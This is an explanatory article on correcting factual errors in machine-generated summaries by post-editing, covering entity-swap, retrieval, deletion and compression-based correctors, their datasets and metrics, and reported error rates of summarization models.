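# Correcting Factual Errors in Generated Summaries by Post-Editing

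## What does it mean to correct a summary rather than rewrite it?

Factual error correction is a task in natural language processing. A program, called a corrector, receives a source text and a machine-written draft summary of it. The corrector finds and repairs the places where the draft misstates the source, and leaves the rest unchanged. The source may be a news article, a patient's notes or a conversation. Here, a factual error is a statement that the source contradicts or does not support. A summary without such errors is factually consistent, even if the source itself is wrong.

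Extractive summarizers copy the most important sentences from the source. Abstractive summarizers compose new sentences, which read better but can distort or invent facts, as Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) explained in their survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*. Correctors for abstractive summaries first appeared in 2020. In *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020) presented one that works by post-editing, which means it corrects the summary after the summarizer has finished. In one of their examples, a CNN report from Jerusalem describes Israel's Memorial Day, but the draft summary attributes the day to France. The corrector replaces "France" with "Israel" and leaves the rest of the summary unchanged.

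Readers may not catch factual errors in a summary themselves, even when they have seen the event it describes. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Kohno, 2026), participants watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later read either an accurate or a misleading AI summary of it. Those who read the misleading summary were significantly less likely to remember the event correctly.

Correcting a summary means editing a draft *y′* into a summary *y″* that the source *x* supports better. The corrected summary must also differ from the draft by as few substitutions, insertions and deletions as possible, while staying fluent and free of repetition. This second condition follows *Reference Matters* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2023), in which college students checked 4,000 dialogue summaries and corrected the faulty ones by hand. An ideal corrector would return the fluent summary, fully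 supported by *x*, with the smallest edit distance from *y′*. It would return a draft without errors unchanged.

Without the second condition, the task becomes ordinary summarization, because a system could ignore the draft, write a new summary from *x*, and fully meet the first condition. Gao and colleagues raised this objection to earlier studies, which mainly judged a corrector by whether an automatic factuality score went up. A new summary can raise that score just as well, and the score doesn't show which errors the corrector repaired.

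Correcting a summary by hand changes less of its wording than rewriting it to match the reference summary, the human-written one that comes with the dataset. BLEU measures this as the overlap of word sequences between two texts, where 1 means identical. On SAMSum, a collection of chat dialogues, faulty drafts scored 0.84 against their hand-corrected versions but only 0.43 against the reference summaries. On DialogSum, a second dialogue collection, the scores were 0.72 and 0.58. A program that makes a draft more like the reference summary therefore changes a lot of wording that was not wrong.

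### A worked example

Ana tells Ben that the landlord might let them keep the dog, that she paid a 400 deposit on Monday and that she is still nervous about it. Ben answers that he will bring the boxes on Friday because the van is free then. A summarizer turns this into the following draft:

> The landlord will let Ana and Ben keep the dog. Ana paid a 500 deposit on Monday and is relaxed about it. Ben will bring the boxes from Leeds on Friday, although the van is free.

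The draft is fluent and has the right people, topics and days. It also has five errors.

| Draft | Dialogue | Kind of error | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *will* let | *might* let | modality error (wrong degree of certainty) | substitute "might" |
| *500* deposit | *400* deposit | number error | substitute "400" |
| *relaxed* | *nervous* | attribute error (wrong description) | substitute "nervous" |
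| *from Leeds* | no counterpart | unsupported detail | delete |
| *although* the van is free | *because* the van is free | link error (wrong relation between statements) | substitute "because" |

The minimal correction reads:

> The landlord might let Ana and Ben keep the dog. Ana paid a 400 deposit on Monday and is nervous about it. Ben will bring the boxes on Friday, because the van is free.

Four substitutions and one deletion correct the draft and leave 30 of its 36 words unchanged. Ana is *still* nervous in the dialogue and simply nervous in the correction, but this omission is not a factual error because summaries are meant to leave things out.

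A rewrite, by contrast, might read, "Ana has paid a deposit of 400 and Ben will bring the boxes on Friday." The dialogue supports all of it, and it might well score higher on factuality. But it drops the dog, Ana's nerves and the van, so anyone who had already approved the draft's coverage would have to check it again.

The number of edits doesn't always determine which correction to make. Deleting "500" takes one edit, as does replacing it, and "Ana paid a deposit on Monday" is consistent with the dialogue. Gao and colleagues told their annotators to prefer substitution and to delete only where substitution is difficult. Under that rule, an annotator would replace "500" with the correct amount but delete "from Leeds", because the dialogue contains nothing to replace it with.

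That makes Leeds a different sort of error from the other four. The 2021 survey by Huang and colleagues separates claims that the source contradicts from claims that it doesn't mention, and illustrates both with a faulty summary of an article about an Italian earthquake. The article places the earthquake north of the city of Lucca. The summary moves it to central Italy, which is a contradiction, and adds at least seven deaths, which appear nowhere in the article. The deaths are arguably a contradiction too, since the article mentions that there were no immediate reports of injuries. Leeds is a clearer case, because the boxes may really be coming from there, but nobody could learn that from the conversation.

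The names of the other errors come from Gao and colleagues, whose examples include "is" for "may be", "proud" for "happy" and "but" for "because". Their scheme also covers the wrong person or object, wrong tense, missing or misplaced negation, wrong verbs, wrong circumstances such as "after" for "during", and pronouns that refer to the wrong person. When their annotators marked errors in real drafts, the most common were wrong entities (people and things) and wrong predicates (what someone did or what happened).

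The idea of correcting a text with few changes is older than the post-editing of summaries. Grammatical error correction applies it to a faulty sentence, with no source to consult, and automatic post-editing of machine translation applies it to a translation, whose source is in another language. The most similar task is correcting claims against evidence, in which a program receives a claim and passages from a trusted knowledge base and changes the claim until it agrees with them. Researchers in all three fields compare a system's output with human corrections where these exist, and Gao and colleagues adopted that practice for summaries.

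### Datasets and scores

Most of the experiments use the same few datasets. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with summaries that stay fairly close to the article's wording; Cao and colleagues took 287,227 training examples from it. XSum also consists of news, but each summary is a single sentence and far more abstractive, so shared words are weaker evidence that the article supports it. SAMSum and DialogSum supply the short dialogues. The news datasets are still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a work on continual learning in frontier models, includes test sets of 400 items built from CNN/DailyMail and 1,250 from XSum, in which a model must judge, yes or no, whether the article supports a summary.

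ROUGE, the standard general-purpose score for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. Factual errors barely affect it. The survey by Huang and colleagues gives an example of two sentences about a vacation in Hawaii that differ only in the word "not", so they share almost all their words but have opposite meanings. Similarly, if the corrected version of the Ana and Ben draft is the reference, the draft matches 30 of its 34 words, or 88%, despite containing five errors.

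Researchers therefore developed scores that compare the summary with the source instead.

- FactCC is a classifier that takes a source and one summary sentence and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent. Its developers trained it on sentences from news articles that they had altered by rule, for instance by swapping names or adding a negation.
- DAE works on smaller pieces. It splits a sentence into the grammatical links between its words and judges each link separately, so that it could accept the link between "Ana" and "paid" and reject the one between "500" and "deposit".
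- Question-answering scores proceed in three steps. A first model turns names and key phrases of the summary into questions ("How much was the deposit?"), a second model answers them from the source, and the score measures how well the answers agree. For the draft above the answers would be 500 and 400.

All of these can be wrong about an individual summary. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported that specially trained detectors and language models used as judges both still had difficulty identifying factual errors accurately.

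### How often summaries contain errors

Early papers repeatedly cite an estimate that about 30% of generated summaries contain factual errors. Cao and colleagues took this figure from a 2018 study of abstractive summarizers and used it to decide how many of their own training summaries to corrupt. But the rate varies across datasets and models. Of the 503 hand-labeled news summaries on which they tested their corrector, only 62 (12%) contained an inconsistency. Dialogue was harder for the systems of the time. Gao and colleagues' annotators found errors in 39.65% of the SAMSum summaries and 43.65% of the DialogSum summaries. Rates for individual models ranged from 26% for BART on SAMSum to 58% for MV-BART, a variant of BART adapted to dialogue, on DialogSum.

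How often newer models make errors in summaries depends a good deal on their size. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four small open models summarize news and dialogues, and used GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, to mark the errors. Depending on the dataset, 64% to 83% of the summaries by Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters were faulty, compared with 17% to 30% for Llama 3.1 with eight billion.

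The most extensive count of faulty summaries from large commercial models comes from Vectara, a company that sells both a detector and a corrector. Each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles, half of them technically demanding and some very long. Vectara's own detector then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as faulty. In the results Vectara published around the release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best, with 3.3% of its summaries counted as faulty. The rate was 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and above 10% for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the models with the strongest reasoning were not the most reliable summarizers. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates from a different automatic judge, on a mixture of tasks that includes summaries, ranging from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for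 Qwen2.5-72B.

The newest figures use different measures. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reported an analysis in which one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the sources. This rate is per claim, and a summary usually contains several. If each of five claims had an independent one-in-nine chance of being unsupported, about 45% of such summaries would contain at least one unsupported claim. Errors probably cluster, which would make the true share lower. In medicine, Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, examined 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that unsupported claims were the main failure of all three models.

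These numbers can't be read as a trend, because the texts changed from single news stories to 32,000-token documents and the judges changed from students with an annotation guide to automatic detectors. On demanding material, several leading models of late 2025 still put an error into more than one in ten summaries, according to a detector.

### Editing afterwards or training beforehand

A post-editing corrector needs only the source and the draft, so it can work with any summarizer without retraining it, even a commercial one whose inner workings are closed to the user. The draft may also already meet other requirements, such as a length limit, a house style or a choice of topics that an editor has approved, which a new summary might break. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for clinical notes, still takes this approach, marking the unsupported spans in a draft and then revising it, all at the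 time of use.

The price is a second pass over every summary. Huang and colleagues object in their 2025 paper that this adds delay and computing, and they try to make the summarizer itself err less. Their raw material is the set of summaries that GPT-4o had marked, 111,897 in all. Faithful summaries serve for ordinary training, which raises the probability of their words. In faulty summaries only the marked spans count against the model, since the rest of the text is usually fine. A setting ε between 0 and 1 fixes the weight of the faulty summaries, and the faithful ones get 1 − ε. The team compared three ways of using the marks, with *p(t)* for the probability that the model assigns to a marked word or word piece *t*:

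- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the marked spans. It adds ε · Σ log *p(t)* to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small.
- Unlikelihood training adds −ε · Σ log(1 − *p(t)*) instead. This penalty is large when the model is confident of a wrong word and shrinks to zero as *p(t)* does.
- Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on faulty ones. Subtracting the original weights θ from each copy gives two sets of changes, τ₊ for the faithful copy and τ₋ for the faulty one. The final model has the weights θ + (1 − ε)τ₊ − ετ₋.

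Gradient ascent helped a little at ε = 0.01, but larger values damaged the model until it could no longer write coherent text. This may be because log *p(t)* has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering the loss by suppressing a word the model has already stopped using. The unlikelihood penalty approaches zero as the word's probability does, and that method gave steady gains even at ε = 0.7.

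With Llama 3.1 8B on SAMSum, the baseline, trained only on faithful summaries, scored 4.58 out of 5 for consistency. Gradient ascent raised the score to 4.64, unlikelihood training to 4.75 and task vector negation to 4.76. GPT-4o both annotated the training data and assigned these scores, so part of the gain may only be a closer fit to its judgments. AlignScore, a separate metric, also rose, from 0.900 to between 0.918 and 0.928.

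The experiment did not include a corrector, so it does not show whether prevention or correction removes more errors for the same money. This kind of prevention also requires access to the summarizer's weights, which customers of a closed commercial model do not have.

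## How do correctors that replace or delete single phrases work?

The first correctors mostly worked on entities (names of people, places and organizations, as well as dates, amounts and other numbers). In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025) say this is because entity errors are very common and swapping one name for another needs little or no rewriting of the sentence around it. Entities are also easy to locate, because standard software called a named-entity recognizer lists them and sorts them by type, giving the corrector a list of phrases to check.

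### Turning the draft into questions

*Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) treats correction as reading comprehension. Its system, SpanFact, blanks out an entity in the draft, uses the sentence with the blank as a question and looks for the answer in the source. In the draft about Ana and Ben, one question would be "Ana paid a ____ deposit on Monday", and the answer in the dialogue is 400. The idea came from question-answering scores for factual consistency, which had agreed well with human judgments.

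SpanFact works in four steps.

1. A named-entity recognizer finds the entities in the draft.
2. SpanFact blanks out one entity and joins the draft to the source, with a start marker in front of both.
3. BERT, a language model that reads a text in both directions at once, turns each token (a word or word piece) into a list of numbers that reflects its context.
4. Two small layers use these numbers to give every token *i* two scores: *s(i)* for how well the answer could start there, and *e(i)* for how well it could end there.

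The scores then become probabilities:

p(start = *i*) = exp *s(i)* / Σ exp *s(j)*

p(end = *i*) = exp *e(i)* / Σ exp *e(j)*

The sums run over all tokens *j*, so each set of probabilities adds up to 1. SpanFact picks the most probable start and end, provided that the end comes fewer than ten positions after the start. It copies the words between them into the blank and moves on to the next entity. It can therefore replace a one-word name with a three-word one. Because SpanFact can only copy, it cannot make up a name, but it can copy the wrong one.

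Dong and colleagues did not need faulty summaries to train the model. They blanked out entities in reference summaries and taught the model to find the same entities in the article. One reference summary describes how the John Lewis Partnership began as a shop on London's Oxford Street. With "London" blanked out, the right answer is where "London" appears in the article. If an entity appeared several times in the article, they preferred the occurrence whose sentence most resembled the question. If it did not appear, they made the start marker the right answer.

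The start marker also serves as a no-answer option. When the model picks it during correction, the original entity goes back into the blank. SpanFact makes a prediction for each blank without separately checking whether the original entity is wrong, and the draft changes only if the prediction differs from that entity.

### One blank at a time, or all at once

SpanFact blanks out one entity at a time and uses the rest of the draft, including any errors, as context for filling the blank. This does little harm when the draft has a single mistake, but when it has several, the remaining errors may mislead the model, and a wrong replacement becomes part of the context for the next blank.

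Dong and colleagues therefore built another version that blanks out all the entities at once and fills the blanks from left to right. For each blank, a small decoder receives the representations of the blank and of the entity it has just filled in, then chooses a start and an end in the source as before. It keeps the five most promising sets of answers as it goes, so an early choice is not final. However, this version also removes the correct entities and has to find them again.

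The table gives the results for BertSumAbs, one of the summarizers whose drafts they corrected. ROUGE-1 is the version of ROUGE that counts single words.

| Dataset | Summary | Question answering | FactCC | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Draft | 72.68 | 76.76 | 41.67 |
| | One blank at a time | 74.93 | 78.69 | 41.53 |
| | All blanks at once | 74.34 | 77.58 | 41.45 |
| XSum | Draft | 12.78 | 23.60 | 37.78 |
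| | One blank at a time | 23.85 | 23.90 | 36.44 |
| | All blanks at once | 24.14 | 25.08 | 36.24 |

On CNN/DailyMail, blanking one entity at a time gave higher factuality scores than blanking all of them at once for all four summarizers tested. On XSum, blanking them all at once scored higher for all three. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the number of errors per summary. CNN/DailyMail drafts contain few errors, so the words around a blank are usually reliable. XSum uses the first sentence of each news story as the reference summary and the rest as the source. Many names in the reference therefore never appear in the source, and summarizers trained on such pairs learn to make up details. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) found factual errors in 92% of model summaries on XSum, compared with 43% on CNN/DailyMail.

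Results on a third dataset, the headline collection Gigaword, fit this explanation. There, blanking one entity at a time worked better for the two summarizers with the higher factuality scores, and blanking all entities at once worked better for the weakest.

SpanFact's large gain in question-answering score on XSum may overstate the improvement in factual accuracy, because the FactCC score barely changed. SpanFact started from a BERT model trained on SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. The model that answered the questions for the score was also a BERT model, trained on a later edition of SQuAD. Part of the gain may come from two similar models giving similar answers about the article.

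Crowd workers also compared SpanFact's corrected CNN/DailyMail summaries with the drafts, without knowing which was which. They judged that it made roughly one or two summaries less factual for every three it made more factual. Each comparison covered 50 articles, and three workers judged each pair. When SpanFact filled one blank at a time, the workers found the corrected summary more factual in 28.6% to 38% of cases, depending on the summarizer, and less factual in 11.3% to 18.7%. When it filled all blanks at once, the ranges were 31.3% to 36% and 13.3% to 19.3%.

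### Trying every swap and ranking the results

SpanFact chooses a replacement without evaluating the finished sentence. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces a corrector, CCGS, that generates the alternative summaries before choosing one. It looks for entities in the draft that do not appear in the source. For each one, it produces a new version of the summary for every source entity of the same type, replacing a date, for example, with each date in the source. A classifier based on BART then scores these versions and the original, and CCGS selects the one with the highest score.

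In one example, a draft dated Ban Ki-moon's election to a second term as UN Secretary-General to 2007, a year the article did not mention. CCGS replaced the year with the article's date, 21 June 2011, which corrected the fact but left a slight grammatical error, "in 21 June 2011".

The training examples came from XSum references in which every entity also appears in the article. These counted as correct, and versions with one entity swapped for another of the same type counted as wrong. If *y₊* is the classifier's score for the correct version and *y₋* its score for a wrong one, training minimizes

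L = XE(*y₊*, 1) + XE(*y₋*, 0) + max(0, *y₋* − *y₊* + γ)

XE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a score moves away from its target, here 1 for the correct version and 0 for the wrong one. The last term adds a penalty unless the correct version scores at least γ higher than the wrong one. Chen and colleagues set γ to zero, so this term adds a penalty only when the wrong version scores higher. They had also tried models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but these could not reliably rank versions that differed in only a few words.

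CCGS changed 13.3% of the XSum summaries written by BART. It had no replacement to try in another 38.4%, either because every entity in the summary already appeared in the source or because the source had no entity of the right type. It kept the original wording in the remaining 48.3%.

Two experts then checked 95 of the changed summaries.

| Experts' judgment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the source | 23.8% | 59.5% |
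| Contains information absent from the source | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Misuses information from the source | 1.7% | 29.1% |

CCGS removed most of the unsupported details but replaced many of them with other errors. The share of faithful summaries rose by 36 percentage points, and the share that misused the source rose by 27. With only 95 summaries, both shares after correction have margins of error of about 12 points.

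Some of the mistakes follow from the rule that a replacement must come from the source and have the same type. One draft correctly reported that Helmut Kohl had died at the age of 87, but the article did not give his age, and CCGS changed it to 39, another number in the text. Another draft called Andrew Marr "one of the most important scientific discoveries in human life". The sentence needed a discovery in place of his name, but CCGS could only substitute another person, and chose Venter. A third draft mentioned three fugitives. A reader could work out that number from the article, but the word "three" did not appear there, so CCGS changed it to two.

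### Retrieving evidence to save time

Correctors that rewrite the whole summary, such as the BART model of Cao and colleagues, take about as much computation to run as the summarizer. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduces RFEC, a corrector designed to be faster. For each sentence of the draft summary, RFEC retrieves the two article sentences that share the longest word sequences with it. RFEC uses these retrieved sentences in place of the full article. It only chooses among the entities in them, so it doesn't generate any text.

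A single pass through BERT gives a vector *u* for each entity in the draft, a vector *v* for each entity in the evidence and a vector *m* for a special error marker. RFEC then computes two probabilities:

P(*u* is wrong) = σ(*u*ᵀ*W*₁*m* + *b*₁)

P(*v* should replace *u*) = σ(*u*ᵀ*W*₂*v* + *b*₂)

The weights *W* and *b* are learned in training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. RFEC replaces a phrase only when the first probability and the highest of the second probabilities both exceed 0.5. One draft wrongly listed Valerie Braham among the 17 people killed in the Paris attacks of January 2015. RFEC marked her name as wrong and replaced it with the name of the actual victim, her husband Philippe Braham.

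RFEC processed 4,024 summaries a minute, compared with 933 for a BART corrector trained on the same data. Without retrieval, when it took whole articles as input, RFEC processed 1,810 a minute, so a good part of its speed comes from retrieval. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.06% for RFEC and 90.93% for BART.

However, that accuracy was measured on 3,000 test summaries, half of which contained a synthetic error made by replacing an entity with a random one of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset. A name from an unrelated story is easy to spot, but it is much harder to detect when a summarizer has confused two people in the same story. RFEC corrected only seven of the 62 summaries with real errors in Cao and colleagues' test set.

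### When the source has no right answer

None of these three systems could repair "from Leeds" in the draft about Ana and Ben, because the dialogue holds no replacement.

SpanFact keeps the error because it was trained to choose the start marker when an entity has no counterpart in the source, and choosing the start marker restores the original word. CCGS would find no other place name in the dialogue, so it would have no alternatives to rank. RFEC would leave the draft unchanged unless a candidate scored above 0.5.

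A corrector can do worse than leave Leeds in. If Ana had also mentioned a sister in York, a corrector that replaces one place name with another might write that the boxes came from York, much as CCGS made Kohl 39. This new error would be harder to catch, because York appears in the source and would pass any check that only compares names.

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* found that the most frequent errors differ by dataset. On CNN/DailyMail, they were pronouns or other references that pointed to the wrong thing, and wrong entities. On XSum, they were information from outside the article and wrong entities. Replacing phrases therefore suits CNN/DailyMail better, while many XSum summaries need something deleted.

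### Deleting by grammatical rule

*FactPEGASUS* (Wan and Bansal, 2022) gives rules for removing unsupported entities from a sentence. An entity counts as unsupported if the article contains no entity with exactly the same spelling. Wan and Bansal used the rules to clean the reference summaries they trained a summarizer on, and other researchers later applied the same rules to finished drafts.

Wan and Bansal first tried replacement, using a stricter rule than CCGS's in which the new entity may contain only words from the old one. If the article has only "Arteta", the rule shortens "Mikel Arteta" to "Arteta". This is safe, but it applied to only 54,036 of the 204,045 training summaries in XSum, whereas the deletion rule changed 152,716.

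Deleting only the entity "Leeds" would leave "Ben will bring the boxes from on Friday". To avoid this, the deletion rule uses a dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. In this sentence, "Leeds" depends on "from". The rule works as follows.

1. It marks the words of the unsupported entity for deletion.
2. It climbs the tree and also marks a preposition above the entity if nothing else hangs from that preposition. Here, it marks "from".
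3. It marks the words that hang from the marked ones, except for parts of compounds, relative clauses and fixed expressions.
4. It deletes everything it has marked.

The result is "Ben will bring the boxes on Friday", as in the minimal correction.

The method works well for entities in prepositional phrases, which can usually be deleted without breaking the sentence. A summary about tap water in "80,000 homes in Lancashire" became one about tap water in homes. The method fails when the entity is the subject or object of a verb. A sentence about the cyclist Becky James winning her second Olympic silver lost its subject and began with "Won". "Cuba urges EU to drop its common position" became "cuba urges to drop its common position". In a how-to guide on stalking, "Call 911 if you think you are in danger" lost the number to call.

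Wan and Bansal also trained summarizers on XSum references cleaned in different ways. The FactCC score was 24.94 with uncleaned references, 25.06 with the replacement rule and 35.77 with the deletion rule. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest word sequence shared with the reference, fell from 32.99 to 32.48 with replacement and to 30.37 with deletion. These scores are for summaries from retrained models, so they don't directly measure how well the rules repair a draft, but they suggest that replacing names could address only a small part of what was wrong with the XSum references.

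### Learning to shorten a sentence

A person who removes a detail usually adjusts the sentence around it. In *Improving Factual Consistency in Summarization with Compression-Based Post-Editing*, Fabbri, Choubey and colleagues (2022) trained a model called CompEdit to do the same. In their example, a draft summary says Wall Street markets closed lower "on the last trading day of 2015" as oil prices languished at $28 a barrel, but the source reports that oil stood at $37.60, up 3% on the day and down 35% over the year.

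| Method | When markets closed lower | How oil prices languished |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | on the last trading day of 2015 | at $28 a barrel for much of the year |
| Swap (CCGS) | unchanged | unchanged |
| Rewrite (ReDRESS) | unchanged | at $37.60 per barrel but remain down 35% over the year |
| Delete (FactPegasus rules) | on 2015 | at a for much of the year |
| Compress (CompEdit) | phrase removed | for much of the year |

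CCGS left the draft unchanged, although the source contained another price. That was arguably the right choice, since $37.60 was the price on one day and the draft needed a price for much of the year. ReDRESS, a corrector that can rewrite the whole summary, brought in new figures from the source and changed the tense halfway through the sentence. The deletion rules removed the unsupported words but left two broken phrases. CompEdit's version is grammatical but has less information than the draft.

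To learn this, a model needs pairs of sentences, one with a superfluous detail and one without. Fabbri and colleagues made such pairs by first training a model to do the opposite. This model, the perturber, learned from an existing collection of long sentences and their shortened versions. It received the short sentence and a list of the entities that were missing from it, and learned to write the long one:

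P(long sentence | short sentence, missing entities)

They used only pairs in which the shorter sentence was at least 75% as long as the longer one. Training on more heavily compressed pairs gave worse results.

They then applied the perturber to reference summaries whose entities all appeared in the source. For each summary, they picked one to three other entities from the source and had the perturber add them. For example, given "The landlord might let Ana and Ben keep the dog" and the entity "Monday", the perturber might produce "The landlord, who met the couple on Monday, might let Ana and Ben keep the dog." Because the perturber isn't given the dialogue, it has to make up a role for Monday, so the added clause is likely to be false.

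CompEdit trains on these pairs in the reverse direction. It receives the source and the longer summary, with special markers around the inserted entities, and learns to restore the original:

P(reference summary | source, longer summary with marked entities)

In the example, only "Monday" is marked, but the model must delete the whole clause about the meeting, so it learns how much of a sentence depends on the marked word. Wan and Bansal had tried to capture this with rules. Access to the source also matters. When Fabbri and colleagues trained a corrector on the sentence-compression data alone, it removed unsupported entities about as well as one with access to the source, but the share of reference entities kept in its summaries was about five points lower.

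When CompEdit corrects a real draft, a simple detector compares the draft's entities with those in the source and marks any that are missing from the source. The model then shortens the sentence. This differs from training, where the inserted entities came from the source and were only out of place, but the difference mattered little in practice. In a comparison of correctors on XSum, CompEdit removed about half of the unsupported entities with hardly any loss of grammaticality, while the deletion rules removed nearly all of them but noticeably damaged the grammar. The entities CompEdit left in were often well-known names, such as those of world leaders.

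Comparing names and numbers also flags details that are correct. One draft described an American held hostage in Syria "for more than three years". The article gave only the year of his abduction, 2012, so CompEdit deleted the phrase, although a reader who knew the article's date could have worked out how long he had been held.

CompEdit can also edit the output of a corrector that rewrites text, such as ReDRESS. One draft summary of an article about a volcanic eruption in Indonesia said that rescue workers were searching for "more than 20 people feared dead" after an eruption on Saturday. ReDRESS changed the quoted phrase to "more victims who may have been killed", which matched the article, but kept "on Saturday", which CompEdit then removed.

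### Errors in words other than names and numbers

These methods can correct two of the five errors in the draft about Ana and Ben. Replacement can turn 500 into 400, and deletion can remove "from Leeds". The other three errors involve "will", "relaxed" and "although", which a named-entity recognizer does not mark, so none of these correctors would examine them.

One of SpanFact's examples of a successful correction has the same problem. In an XSum draft, a Muslim school had been accused of breaching equality law "by refusing to wear headscarves". SpanFact correctly changed "muslim" to "catholic", but in the corrected sentence the school still refuses to wear headscarves.

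A corrector may be unable to fix a wrong entity if the right replacement is an ordinary noun. The draft summary of a story about the actor Sawyer Sweeten said he shot himself "on Raymond", a fragment of the title of his television series. The article placed the shooting on the front porch. RFEC identified "Raymond" as an error but could not correct it, because "front porch" isn't a name and so was not among the candidate replacements.

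Lee, Li and Ouyang measured this limitation on DeFacto, a collection of faulty news summaries with human corrections. CompEdit changed only 6.03% of the faulty summaries. On FRANK, where information from outside the article is common, it changed 77%.

Dong and colleagues planned to extend SpanFact to noun phrases, verbs and clauses. The obvious way is to blank out every word in turn. Yamada and Arase (2026) do this in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, but only to detect errors. Their model tries to match each blanked word to a word in the source and treats a weak match as a sign of an error. It detects unsupported details much better than contradictions, finding 50.1% of the clearly unsupported text in news summaries but only 16.6% of the clearly contradictory text. In one article, a pharmacists' association opposes laws that would bar its members from taking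 part in executions, but in the summary it "urged" such laws. The model missed this error because it matched "urged" to "oppose" with high confidence, probably because the surrounding words were so similar.

*Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) can replace words of any kind. It uses a masked diffusion language model, which writes by filling blanks in any order rather than left to right. A detector scores every token of the draft, the system blanks out the most suspicious ones, and the diffusion model fills them in while the rest of the draft stays fixed. Unlike SpanFact, the diffusion model can use words that don't appear in the source.

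They tested it on DialogSum, where the system had to use each full dialogue to correct a summary drafted from only the first half. It raised AlignScore from 0.851 to 0.879 with an edit distance of 0.09, where 0 means no change, compared with 0.77 for a completely new summary. These are averages, so they don't show whether the system repaired verbs and adjectives as well as names.

The system did best when it corrected only the quarter of summaries that the detector scored as riskiest. When it corrected all summaries, AlignScore reached only 0.858, because many drafts needed no repair. For summaries drafted from the complete dialogue, the improvement was smaller, from 0.826 to 0.836.

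## How can a model learn to correct errors when few corrected summaries exist?

A corrector that can turn "will" into "might" or "although" into "because" must be free to rewrite any word. To learn this, it needs many faulty summaries paired with their corrections. To make each pair, a person has to read the source, find the errors and repair them by hand. Gao and colleagues' annotators produced only 1,666 corrections, whereas CNN/DailyMail contains hundreds of thousands of reference summaries. Most researchers therefore take a reference summary, assume that it is correct, put an error into it and train a model to restore the original.

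### Swapping facts

Cao and colleagues published the basic method in 2020. Each training example consists of a source *d*, a reference summary *s* and a version *s′* of that summary that may contain an error. In 30% of the examples, a program creates *s′* by replacing one detail of *s*. In the rest, *s′* is identical to *s*. The program makes the four kinds of error that Cao and colleagues saw most often when they read 100 machine-written summaries.

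- Entity swaps (35,113 examples) replace a name with another name of the same type from the source.
- Pronoun swaps (20,204) replace a pronoun with another of the same grammatical case, such as "he" with "she".
- Date swaps (16,858) replace a date with another date from the source.
- Number swaps (13,408) do the same with numbers.

One reference summary reports that 100 passengers and crew members fell ill on the cruise ship Celebrity Infinity. The program changes 100 to 95, which is the article's figure for sick passengers without the crew. To find this error, a corrector has to work out what each number refers to, because 95 also appears in the article and a check for whether it occurs there would miss the mistake.

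The corrector is a BART model. It reads *s′* and *d*, with a marker between them, and writes the corrected summary one token at a time. Training maximizes the probability of the reference summary:

log P(*s* | *s′*, *d*) = Σ log P(*sₜ* | *s₁*, …, *sₜ₋₁*, *s′*, *d*)

Here *sₜ* is the token at position *t*, and the sum covers every token in the summary. BART was a natural choice because its developers had already trained it to restore sentences with missing words.

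The corrector restored the exact original wording in 62.13% of 5,780 test summaries with synthetic errors, but it repaired only 11 (17.74%) of the 62 summaries in which real summarizers had made errors.

The gap comes mostly from real errors that the corrector didn't detect, and less from ones it failed to repair. It changed about 95% of the summaries with synthetic errors, but only 19 of the 62 with real ones. When it did change a summary, it succeeded about 65% of the time on synthetic errors and 58% of the time (11 of 19) on real ones. The two success rates aren't quite comparable, since the test on synthetic errors required an exact match and the test on real errors relied on human judgment.

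### Why real errors went unnoticed

The training data probably encouraged this. In 70% of the examples the right answer was a copy of the input, and in the others it differed by a single swap. For a model trained this way, copying is the best guess whenever an error doesn't resemble one of the four swaps.

Training data made from Ana and Ben's conversation using the four rules could not contain any of the draft's five errors. The rules could change a correct summary to say that Ben pays the deposit, or that Ana pays it on Friday. They could not change 400 to 500, because a replacement has to come from the source and the dialogue contains no other number. They also could not produce "from Leeds", "relaxed", "will" or "although".

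Some real errors also need more than a swap. One article about an attack by al-Shabaab militants reported 147 dead, including 142 students, and 19 people in critical condition. The draft summary gave the number in critical condition as "147 people, including 142 students." The corrector changed 147 to 19 but left in "including 142 students," so the new sentence had 142 students among 19 people.

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared real errors with two kinds of synthetic ones. They generated the first kind with rules like those of Cao and colleagues, adding negation and random noise. For the second, they used a model to paraphrase a reference summary and took its tenth-best version, which was more likely to contain factual errors.

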